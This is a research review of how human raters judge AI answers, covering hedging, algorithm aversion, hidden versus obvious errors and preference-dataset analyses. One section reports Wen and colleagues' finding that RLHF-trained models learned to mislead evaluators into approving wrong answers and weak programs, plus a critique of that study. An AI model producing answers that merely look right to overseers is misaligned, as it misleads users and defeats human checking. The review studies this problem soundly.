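Hedges are hard to interpret because they don't always express doubt. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that people also hedge to be polite, to show respect to superiors and to avoid blame. Even when the doubt is real, it's unclear how much there is, since people use "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%. Small changes in phrasing can also affect how the speaker comes across. In a 2016 study covered by the review, "It is 60% certain" seemed more trustworthy, while "I am 60% certain" seemed more agreeable and engaging.

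Deferring to the user sounds modest but may mean giving up a correct answer. The experiments on agreement suggest that users often like such deference, so it could raise the rating of a worse response. The uncertainty that models express also varies with the social situation. Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions while assigning them different roles. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, but most models did so less often in a neutral setting.

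Refusals caused the largest drop in quality ratings in Hosking's first experiment. Raters are usually right to object to a refusal, because someone with a reasonable question has received no answer. But a refusal can be better than a confident error, and a rater who doesn't recognize the error won't realize this. Ulmer and colleagues cite a test from March 2025 in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined.

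Much of the apparent conflict with moral psychology arises because participants were answering different questions. Steyvers's participants judged whether an answer was correct, and Hosking's crowdworkers rated quality and errors. Neither group rated honesty. Someone who thinks an answer is less likely to be correct after reading "I am not sure" believes the assistant, and may even think it more honest for saying so.

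Some of the conflict remains because Sah and colleagues' credibility ratings included trust and liking, and modest advisers still scored lower when participants had no feedback. Any credit they got for honesty did not make up for seeming less able. However, "30% confident" is only a number, and admitting more fully what they didn't know might have helped the advisers' reputations more. A direct test would show raters the same correct answer with each kind of humility and have them rate the assistant's honesty and competence separately from the quality of the response.

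### When a hedge deserves a lower rating

Hedging a correct answer can do harm. Participants without feedback moved less towards a modest adviser's estimate even when it was right, and a person who reads that the limit is "probably" eight tablets may feel free to take ten. If an assistant has excellent grounds for an answer, "probably" understates them, and a rater is right to prefer the plain statement. But the lower limit for people with liver disease is a fact about the dose, and removing it would make the answer worse.

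It is less obvious what to do when an assistant hedges because it really is unsure, and then turns out to be right. Penalizing the hedge may seem unfair, but it can still encourage honesty if confident errors cost enough. Suppose a response conveys confidence *q*, from 0 to 1, and loses (1 − *q*)² points if the answer is right and *q*² points if it is wrong. If such answers are right with probability *t*, the average loss is

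*t*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *t*)*q*²

which is smallest when *q* equals *t*. An assistant that is right 60% of the time loses 0.24 points on average if it conveys 60% confidence and 0.40 if it always sounds certain. Honest hedging is the better strategy, even though every hedged answer that proves right loses some points.

This depends on raters noticing the errors. Suppose they catch only one wrong answer in five, roughly the ratio in Hosking's experiment when the models had no special instruction, and score the other wrong answers as correct. The same assistant then appears right 92% of the time. Its average loss is 0.18 if it conveys 60% confidence but 0.08 if it always sounds certain. Real raters do not use this formula, but the problem does not depend on its details. The more often raters miss confident errors, the more their penalty on hedging favors an assistant that sounds sure of everything.

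## How people react to the AI mistakes they see and miss

Raters catch some errors, and how harshly they react depends on who or what made the error and how obvious it was. The best-known research on this concerns algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs as well or better. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) uses the term more narrowly, for people's tendency to trust and use an algorithm less after seeing it err than they would a human they had seen err. A general dislike of machines and a harsher reaction to their errors have different consequences for preference data.

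### Betting on a person or a model

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between human and machine forecasts with money at stake. In the first of five studies, participants acted as business school admissions officers and forecast the class percentile that real past students had reached. They saw each applicant's test scores, interview quality, work experience and a few other facts. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

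Participants in three groups first went through 15 applicants. One group made forecasts and then saw the true results, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, and the third saw both kinds of forecast. A control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more applicants would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

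The other studies varied this design. In the second, everyone saw both kinds of forecast, and the researchers compared three payment rules. In Studies 3a and 3b, participants instead ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, and their pay depended on a single forecast. In the fourth, participants chose between the model's forecasts and those of a participant from the first study. The table gives the average error in the forecasts that counted for pay.

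| Study | Participants | Task | Alternative to the model | Human error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361 | Students | Oneself | 26.6 percentiles | 22.1 percentiles |
| 2 | 206 | Students | Oneself | 28.6 percentiles | 22.6 percentiles |
| 3a | 410 | Airlines | Oneself | 8.9 ranks | 4.5 ranks |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airlines | Oneself | 8.3 ranks | 4.3 ranks |
| 4 | 354 | Students | Another person | 26.6 percentiles | 22.0 percentiles |

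In all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it was always the better bet. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters perform, and 610 of them saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen both were among the least likely to bet on the model. Even among those who had seen the model do better, the reluctance to choose it was still significant in three of the four studies.

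Confidence ratings followed a similar pattern. In the first study, the control group rated its confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's forecasts. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had seen only their own, a difference that could have been due to chance. Seeing the human forecaster's errors significantly lowered confidence in that forecaster only in the fourth study, where the forecaster was someone other than the participant.

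Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing them make the same mistake. Their studies did not match individual mistakes, but the humans' errors were larger on average, so if anything people had more reason to lose confidence in the humans.

Some of the lost confidence was a sensible correction. In Study 3b, control participants expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 16.7 right themselves. The model actually got 6.0 right, and participants got 2.2. People who had seen the model's forecasts expected it to get 15.2 right, and people who had seen only their own forecasts expected to get 8.4 right themselves. Both estimates were about half those of the control group, so on this measure participants lost proportionally no more confidence in the model than in themselves.

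Participants' choices are harder to defend, because many bet against the model even when they still expected it to be exactly right more often than they would be. Among these people, 55% of those who had seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. One possible reason is that participants thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may expect a model to repeat an error that a person would correct.

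### Trust before the first mistake

People can also show algorithm appreciation, giving advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm. In research on logic problems, people agreed more with the same argument when it came from a computer. On matters of taste, such as books and jokes, they have relied more on friends.

Before seeing any forecasts, Dietvorst's control groups were also more confident in the model than in themselves, by 3.04 to 2.70 in the first study and 3.75 to 2.92 in Study 3b. Appreciation and aversion can therefore occur in the same task, with people favouring the model at first and turning against it once they see its mistakes.

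How people react to a machine's errors also depends on whether using one seems normal. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) described either a human or an algorithm as the conventional choice, one that had done the job for ten years, that 85% of the field used, and that the system depended on. Participants then read that one of the two had made errors in a test. In a college admissions story, it failed to identify 16 of 30 students who never graduated. In a factory story, it missed 12 of 30 faulty speakers.

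The 1,199 participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious and concerning the errors were, and said whether a human or an algorithm should do the job in future. The last two columns show how many recommended the one that had just made the errors.

| Story | Conventional choice | Severity, human erred | Severity, algorithm erred | Recommended erring human | Recommended erring algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
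| Admissions | Human | 4.23 | 5.01 | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithm | 4.60 | 4.91 | 18% | 19% |
| Speakers | Human | 4.68 | 5.36 | 48% | 6% |
| Speakers | Algorithm | 4.93 | 5.16 | 7% | 31% |

When the algorithm was described as the conventional choice, participants no longer favoured the human in their recommendations for admissions, and they favoured the algorithm for speakers. But they had also read that replacing the conventional choice would disrupt the system, which is a practical reason to keep it whatever they thought of its errors. The severity ratings are a better measure of forgiveness, and participants still rated the algorithm's errors as worse. In the admissions story, that gap narrowed mainly because they judged the human more harshly, rather than the algorithm more gently. If the same holds for AI assistants, people may judge AI and human errors more similarly as assistants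 become an ordinary place to get an answer, but they won't necessarily become more forgiving.

### Obvious mistakes

A model that overestimates Iceland's population by 30 million is as wrong as one that overestimates Ethiopia's by the same amount, but far more people will notice the error about Iceland. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman (2026), in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, call a mistake blatant if even people with limited expertise confidently recognize it. In four experiments, they tested whether such mistakes put people off more than their size alone would explain.

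People were less willing to rely on an adviser after blatant mistakes than after equally wrong ones that were harder to spot. This held for a predictive model in an estimation task and for a large language model in a reasoning task. In both experiments, participants avoided a human adviser after a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm. A direct replication of an influential earlier study suggested that blatant mistakes had contributed to the algorithm aversion found in that study. Some apparent prejudice against machines may therefore be a reaction to foolish-looking errors, whoever makes them.

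Raising participants' expertise weakened the effect in one of the experiments. If this also applies to raters, those who know least about a subject should be most influenced by how obvious an error is.

People also judge a model more harshly for errors on tasks they think are easy. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies that show this. Papenmeier and colleagues found that people considered a predictive model less accurate when it failed at tasks described as "easy" than at tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible", and Raux and Dreyfuss found much the same. When a person fails at an easy task, it is usually reasonable to infer that they would fail at harder ones, since somebody who can't add up a restaurant bill probably can't do a company's accounts. The inference is less reliable with AI, because a model can fail at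 something people find trivial and still be right about something they find hard.

### Accuracy that seemed to change

Raters look for faults, sometimes for hours, and this may itself affect how good a system seems to them. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, asked 107 people to review three rounds of 30 photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had placed the boxes by hand and kept them 80% accurate in every round. Some participants only said whether each result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones.

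On average, participants thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first. Those who had corrected the boxes described the change more negatively than those who had only judged them, though this difference was barely significant. Believing that the system was learning from their feedback made no difference. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

The opposite happened in two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people. Participants checked a program that sorted textbook passages into history or computer science and listed the five words that had most influenced each decision. This program was also right 80% of the time in every round, but participants thought it was improving.

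Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that errors about faces are obvious, whereas judging which words matter is partly a question of opinion. However, whether a passage comes from a history book is not a matter of opinion. The researchers also excluded anyone who identified less than 75% of the system's errors, so the remaining participants had recognized most errors in all three experiments. The lists of words may have made the system's mistakes seem more reasonable. The experiments did not separate these explanations, but they show that people's impression of accuracy can rise or fall while accuracy stays the same.

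### What remains when both responses come from AI

A rater who becomes stricter during a session may give every response a lower score, but in a comparison one of the two responses still has to win. The same applies to a dislike of machines. Suppose a rater scores each response like this:

score = merit − *m* − *k* × noticed errors

Merit is everything else the rater likes about the response, *m* is a fixed penalty for coming from a machine, and *k* is the penalty for each error the rater notices. The difference between responses A and B is then

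score of A − score of B = (merit of A − merit of B) − *k* × (noticed errors in A − noticed errors in B)

The machine penalty *m* has disappeared because both responses came from AI. A reward model trained on pairs learns only which response won, so it can't learn this penalty. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2025) lists five causes of the aversion. Four of them, including a desire for agency and a belief that human experts have unique knowledge, don't depend on the machine making an error. These four cancel out if they lower the ratings of both responses equally.

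The fifth is what Sunstein and Gaffe call "asymmetrical forgiveness", in which people react more negatively to algorithmic errors than to human ones. This makes *k* larger in the formula, and *k* does not cancel. Asymmetrical forgiveness also fits the finding that people judge machines more by outcomes and humans more by intentions. The cancellation would fail if one response seemed more machine-like than the other, or if a developer mixed human-written answers into the comparisons.

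A large *k* penalizes errors, as it should, but only those the rater notices. Suppose raters notice an obvious error 90% of the time and a hidden one 10% of the time. A response then loses 0.9*k* on average for an obvious error and 0.1*k* for a hidden one, so a response with eight hidden errors loses less than a response with one obvious error. The difference is larger still if blatant mistakes also lower people's opinion of the source, as Müller-Trede's experiments suggest.

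Ratings like these still help train a developer's model to avoid obvious errors, which is an improvement. Obvious errors can also be a valid cue that a response contains worse mistakes the rater has missed. The ratings do harm when the response with fewer obvious errors has worse ones that nobody notices, because they can then favor that response.

Researchers have tested only parts of this argument.

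| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People judge a machine's errors more harshly than a human's. | Measured, though the gap depends on which seems conventional (Tariq and colleagues). |
| A general dislike of machines cancels between two AI responses. | Follows from the arithmetic. None of these experiments tested it with raters. |
| Blatant mistakes do more damage than equally wrong subtle ones. | Measured by whether people went on relying on the adviser (Müller-Trede and colleagues), not by ratings of responses. |
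| Raters prefer a response with a hidden error to one with an obvious error. | Predicted. It fits the assertiveness experiment, in which crowdworkers missed most factual errors. |
| Raters mark down a response for admitting a mistake. | Predicted only. |

### Admitting a mistake

The prediction about admissions follows because an admission makes a hidden error visible. Suppose an assistant has told the person with the toothache that twelve tablets a day are safe, and the person now asks whether to take them with food. One reply answers the question and adds that the earlier figure was wrong and the limit is eight, while another only answers the question. A rater who had believed the figure of twelve would notice the error only after reading the reply that corrects it.

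Suppose an assistant makes a mistake, and a rater compares two possible next replies, only one of which corrects it. A careful rater would blame the earlier message, which both replies share, and credit the reply that corrects it. But seeing the correction may make a rater less confident in the assistant, and they may choose the reply that didn't mention a mistake. Training on such choices would discourage corrections that users need.

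The research on character suggests the opposite, because admitting a mistake is a sign of honesty, which people value highly. Explaining the error may also help. *Perfection Not Required?* (2021) describes earlier work by Dzindolet and colleagues, who found that people distrusted an automated system more after seeing it err, unless they learned why it might make errors. But the explanations also increased trust and reliance when these weren't warranted. An assistant that gives a plausible excuse along with its correction might not be rated any lower, and might even gain more trust than it should.

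A direct test would compare two replies that both give the correct limit of eight, but only one would say that the earlier figure was wrong. The test should separate raters who knew the right dose from the start from raters who didn't, because the admission reveals the error only to raters who had missed it.

### Evaluators before and after RLHF

If raters penalize only the errors they notice, training on their judgments could leave people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

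The researchers used two tasks whose correct answers they knew. In the first, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a short program. They trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a more general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to check programs with a few simple tests.

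The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, and the students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model had produced each answer or program.

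| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in answers evaluators approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers they accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. When models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong about two-choice questions 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

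Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of individual evaluators in the three setups, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and they spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so laziness doesn't explain it either. When the researchers instead rewarded the models for being correct, the models improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

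Evaluators in this study judged only whether each answer was right, so their errors don't show that an impression of character influenced them. The study concerns the simpler problem that people with limited time accept wrong answers that look right.

### Whether ordinary RLHF has this effect

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) argues that flaws in the training setup may account for much of the result. In the question task, the training software cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it had no way to check the answers, and the policy had little chance to learn the right ones.

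Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Without the full passages, the newer model did little better than chance, so most of the gain came from access to the text. They did not repeat the human evaluation or the training with the task-specific reward.

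The programming result is less vulnerable. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

A version of the critique *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* includes a reply from Wen's team. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because real people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long document. They add that training software commonly cuts long texts. Limited time is a fair defense of withholding the passage from the reward model, but not from the policy, because a supervisor's lack of time does not stop an AI from reading the document it has to answer questions about.

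The evaluators accepted more wrong answers, and the critics do not dispute this. It is still uncertain how often ordinary RLHF would cause it. The question task shows what can happen when training cannot reward accuracy, so its numbers are a poor guide to training that can.

### How supervisors come to trust too little or too much

The same problem affects anyone who has to approve an AI's work but can't check all of it. Suppose one system is right 95% of the time and its errors are all obvious. Another is right 80% of the time, but the supervisor notices only one in ten of its errors. The first system will seem 95% accurate and the second 98%, so a supervisor who judges them by the errors they notice will prefer the less accurate system.

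Excessive distrust can start with a single memorable failure. In an exploratory analysis, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that when trusting an AI made people do worse, they trusted it less on the next task and their performance suffered. Trust grew over time among people who could see that the system was usually accurate, a correction that supervisors miss if they don't learn the outcomes.

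High stakes can also increase distrust. Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, found that people were less willing to use an algorithm when a decision was especially important, even though the algorithm was recognizably better than a human expert.

Supervisors can underuse a good system without being prejudiced against it. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* describes a mathematical model by Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan in which a person oversees a machine that makes critical decisions. The work context can prevent the person from learning whether the machine decides better than they do. For example, a supervisor who overrules a recommendation may never find out what would have happened had they followed it.

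Unnoticed errors are enough to make people trust an AI too much. After the model was trained with RLHF, Wen's evaluators accepted more wrong answers to the questions and more often marked wrong answers as correct with complete confidence. A supervisor who is that confident has no particular reason to ask for help or a second opinion.

One person may make both mistakes about the same assistant. A pharmacist who catches it in a silly error about paracetamol may stop asking it about drugs, where they could catch its other errors, but keep trusting it about employment law, where they could not.

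Approval rates can hide this from developers. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points although the programs were barely more likely to be correct, so a developer who looked only at approval would have reported a much better model. Wen and colleagues point out that reading a sample of the answers may not reveal the problem, because the answers can mislead developers in the same way they mislead evaluators.

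## What preference datasets show raters rewarding

Preference data contains both the responses raters chose and those they rejected, so researchers can look for what the chosen ones have in common, which an approval rate alone doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues did this with 23 features they had picked in advance. Three newer studies cover more datasets and features, making it possible to compare warmth, confidence and humility with plainer qualities such as length.

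The datasets differ in who wrote the responses and who judged them.

| Dataset | Responses | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Early Anthropic models | Annotators talking to the model |
| Arena | Pairs of competing models | Visitors to the site |
| PRISM | Up to four of 21 models, answering the same prompt | Crowdworkers, often discussing values or controversial topics |
| Community Alignment | One model, prompted for four answers with diverse values | Annotators in five countries |
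| Reddit | Comments on the site | Other users, through upvotes |
| MultiPref | Pairs of AI responses | Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo |

### Features nobody chose in advance

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) started by using an algorithm to find features, rather than testing a preset list, which can reveal only the features on it. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and programming, because correctness may decide those comparisons and their method is unlikely to detect it. Their results therefore concern advice, opinion and conversation, and cannot show whether raters prefer a pleasant manner to a correct answer.

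The method has three steps.

1. Find how the responses differ. Software turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, using about four for each pair. With so few available, a feature tends to capture one recognizable contrast, such as a list versus a paragraph.

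2. Put each feature into words. A language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and proposes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model uses that description to mark which response fits it better in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate with the feature's actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features in a dataset pass.

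3. Estimate how the feature relates to raters' choices. The formula resembles the one Sharma and colleagues used, but tests one feature at a time and includes the difference in word count. A feature should therefore get no credit merely for appearing in longer answers.

The first two steps establish which preferences a dataset can measure, without using the raters' choices. PRISM's 21 models differed in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment used a single model that varied the content of its responses but kept a fairly consistent style. If tone has little effect in Community Alignment, that may be because the responses its annotators compared differed little in tone.

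The researchers report each result as a change in win rate, which is the percentage-point difference between how often a response wins when it has more of the feature and how often it wins when its rival does. A change of −14 points means the response with more of the feature wins about 43% of the time and its rival about 57%.

### Uncertain answers and missing answers

Several of the features concern how sure a response sounds.

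| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Arena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
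| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

Most of these results could reflect the confidence heuristic, but the HH-RLHF feature combines uncertainty with deflection. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, the closest match was a response that deflected the question by expressing confusion or ignorance. A response can hedge and still answer the question, as in "The maximum is probably eight." A rater who marks down "I'm not sure what you mean" may only want an answer, and need not think less of the speaker.

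The Community Alignment feature comes closer to describing responses that hedge but still answer the question, and it had almost no effect. One annotator in that dataset liked a response that recommended different levels of a foreign language for different jobs, and called a competing response "too strict". Raters can evidently accept a qualified answer when the qualification is informative.

PRISM's participants penalized both taking a firm side and declining to take one, and they preferred a neutral, formal tone by 9 points. They may have inferred that a speaker who gives a confident opinion on abortion is less fair-minded. More simply, a firm opinion may also have annoyed participants who disagreed with it.

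These features also miss a lot. In HH-RLHF, they achieved only 30% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting which response raters preferred, compared with 93% for Arena. The penalty for uncertainty is therefore one part of a pattern that the researchers mostly could not describe.

### Testing named traits

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, started from a list of 40 named traits, such as "has a friendlier tone" and "makes more confident statements". An AI annotator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each pair and selected the response that showed more of a trait, or reported that the trait didn't apply. The researchers then compared these labels with the raters' choices, using a measure they call strength:

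strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator selected one response over the other. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far the annotator's selections agree with the raters' choices beyond chance. Chance agreement is 50% here, so κ is twice the agreement rate minus 1. Strength runs from −1 to 1 and is, leaving ties aside, the share of all pairs in which raters chose the response with more of the trait, minus the share in which they chose the one with less. In Arena, for example, one response seemed more factually correct in 30% of pairs, and voters chose that response about 68% of the time, which gives a κ of about 0.35 and a strength of 0.11.

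| Trait | Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| More structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| More confident | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| More polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Friendlier | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| More empathetic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

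Strength combines how much raters favor a trait with how often the responses differ in it, so the ranking is easy to misread. Arena's responses differed in verbosity in 96% of pairs, but voters chose the wordier one only about 58% of the time. When the responses differed in confidence, voters chose the more confident one about 62% of the time. When they differed in apparent factual correctness, voters chose the more correct one even more often, but fewer pairs differed in this way.

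The correctness labels behind this result may be unreliable. Two of the researchers labeled 101 Arena comparisons by hand, and where both they and Gemini thought correctness was relevant, they agreed with Gemini on which response was more correct only 64% of the time. Gemini's correctness labels also tended to match its labels for formatting, length and confidence. This may be because better answers have all these qualities. But if Gemini mistakes confident, well-organized answers for correct ones, some of the voters' apparent preference for correctness is actually a preference for confidence and formatting.

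Other labels have similar problems. The two researchers themselves agreed on which response was more confident only 67% of the time. In a separate comparison of models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated much more polite than GPT-4o (a relative score of 0.47) when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the labeling, but somewhat less polite (−0.22) when Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

If the labels are roughly right, the strengths for politeness, friendliness and empathy in MultiPref and PRISM are the best evidence in these datasets that raters reward warmth. They are close to or above those for confidence. Arena's voters hardly responded to warmth. But strength does not adjust for length, and MultiPref's raters strongly preferred wordier responses, so a friendly response with an extra sentence of sympathy could gain from the added length alone.

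Admitting limits made raters barely more likely to prefer a response in MultiPref and PRISM, and slightly less likely in Arena. If raters valued these admissions as honesty, as research on human character suggests they might, the benefit was too small to outweigh whatever they disliked about them. This measure has the same flaw as the uncertainty features, because a response that admits a limit may also leave the question unanswered.

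Raters' preferences about manner also vary by dataset. Movva and colleagues also had an AI judge look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasized harms helped on Reddit and hurt in Community Alignment. Claims such as "raters reward warmth" or "raters reward confidence" therefore need to specify which raters and what they were talking about.

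### Experts, non-experts and an AI judge

If displays matter most to people who can't check an answer, experts should respond to them less than non-experts do. In MultiPref, experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged the same 10,000 pairs, so their judgments can be compared. Findeis and colleagues split the human judgments into four sets, two from experts and two from non-experts.

| Trait | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
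|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

Experts, non-experts and the AI judge all favored the same traits, the experts least strongly and the AI judge most. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts and AI judges may follow simpler rules. The differences are small, though, and the largest are in length, formatting and formality, which are weak evidence of kindness or honesty. The AI judge's results may matter most to developers because, on this evidence, replacing human raters with a judge such as GPT-4 Turbo would strengthen the preference for long, neatly formatted answers.

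### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model on April 5, 2025. At about the same time, Arena's voters were judging an experimental version that the public could not download. Users noticed that the two versions behaved differently, and the Arena team later published a set of the experimental version's responses. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts and had their annotator compare the answers.

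In this comparison, strength measures how consistently the annotator selected the Arena version as showing more of a trait. Strength was 0.97 for verbosity, meaning that the annotator found the Arena version wordier in at least 97% of pairs. It was 0.95 for enthusiasm, 0.92 for both friendliness and complimenting the user's question, and 0.84 for empathy. The Arena version was also less formal and very slightly less likely to acknowledge its limits.

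The Arena version was longer and more heavily formatted as well as friendlier, and the comparison covers only how the two versions wrote, so it can't show whether charm wins votes. In the Arena votes from the summer of 2024 that Findeis and colleagues analyzed, length and formatting had strengths of 0.16 and 0.17, while friendliness and compliments each had 0.02. If voters' tastes had not changed much by the following spring, the length and formatting probably helped the Arena version more than its compliments did.

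Arena's voters judged what a response did as well as its manner, and they often preferred one that fulfilled an unsafe request to one that refused. When Movva and colleagues reversed the result of 1,000 such comparisons and recalculated the rankings, Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

### What people said they wanted

The preferences raters reveal through their choices may differ from the ones they state. Chen and colleagues compared the two in PRISM, whose 1,396 participants completed a survey before talking to any model. In the survey, they rated the importance of various qualities in an AI's responses from 0 to 100. Being helpful and relevant averaged 89.6, being factual and informative 88.7, and reflecting the participant's own values only 54.2.

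Each participant then held about six conversations. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The researchers measured twelve features of the text and estimated how each related to the ratings with the others held constant. They compared only answers that the same participant rated for the same prompt, and adjusted for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. The table gives the change in rating for an increase of one standard deviation in a feature, a typical amount by which answers to one prompt differed.

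| Feature | Change in rating, in points |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.19 |
| Validation phrases | +0.09 |
| Caution markers | +0.05 |
| Refusal or "as an AI" language | −2.14 |

Length had the largest effect, although the survey never mentioned it. The effect was still modest, since the best and worst answers to a prompt were typically 52 points apart. Phrases that should sound kind or careful made almost no difference.

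Chen and colleagues found that participants who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants thought were strong in it. The extra weight averaged 0.93 points, or 0.85 when the researchers tested the different measures together. When they measured the quality using a text feature meant to represent it, the extra weight averaged only 0.09 points, which could easily have been chance.

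Stated preferences therefore did predict ratings, but through the qualities people perceived. Those perceptions depended on cues, as the lens model would suggest. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, but the density of numbers and proper names was almost unrelated to that impression. A rater who wants facts can thus end up rewarding length.

Preferring the longer answers is not necessarily a mistake. Nobody checked whether they were more accurate, and the survey item was about "factual and informative" responses, so a longer answer could deserve a higher score for containing more information. PRISM's models date from late 2023, and their answers had a length cap. The median answer was only 57 words, and about one in eight stopped mid-sentence. Another 30 words may have improved such an answer, but that doesn't mean people want long answers to be even longer.

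Participants were better at stating a preference when it was concrete. Those whose written feedback asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. Their ranking of abstract qualities such as factuality and creativity did not predict the weight they gave length.

The survey had no questions about how much participants valued kindness, modesty or honesty about mistakes, so it cannot be used to compare their stated and revealed preferences for character.

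### Is length a rival to character?

The three studies differ on how much PRISM participants reward warmth. Findeis and colleagues found that participants tended to choose polite, friendly and empathetic answers. Movva and colleagues estimated that offering generic emotional support instead of practical advice raised the win rate by 7 points. But Chen and colleagues found that validation phrases and positive sentiment added only a fraction of a point.

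One reason is that the studies adjusted for different things. Findeis and colleagues didn't adjust for other features, Movva and colleagues adjusted for length, and Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, ten other features and the model that wrote the answer. If one of the 21 models is both friendlier and more capable than the rest, an estimate without adjustment counts preferences for its ability as preferences for friendliness. But if participants liked that model because it was friendly, adjusting for the model removes the effect the researchers are looking for. The true effect could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

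The studies also measured warmth differently. Chen and colleagues counted phrases such as "great question", "I understand" and "thank you for sharing". This count doesn't separate sympathy that fits the situation from stock phrases, which should have little effect on people who judge character. The near-zero result is therefore weaker evidence against character judgments than it looks. The measure of caution counts warnings and advice to seek professional help, but not "probably" or "I'm not sure", so it doesn't capture hedging.

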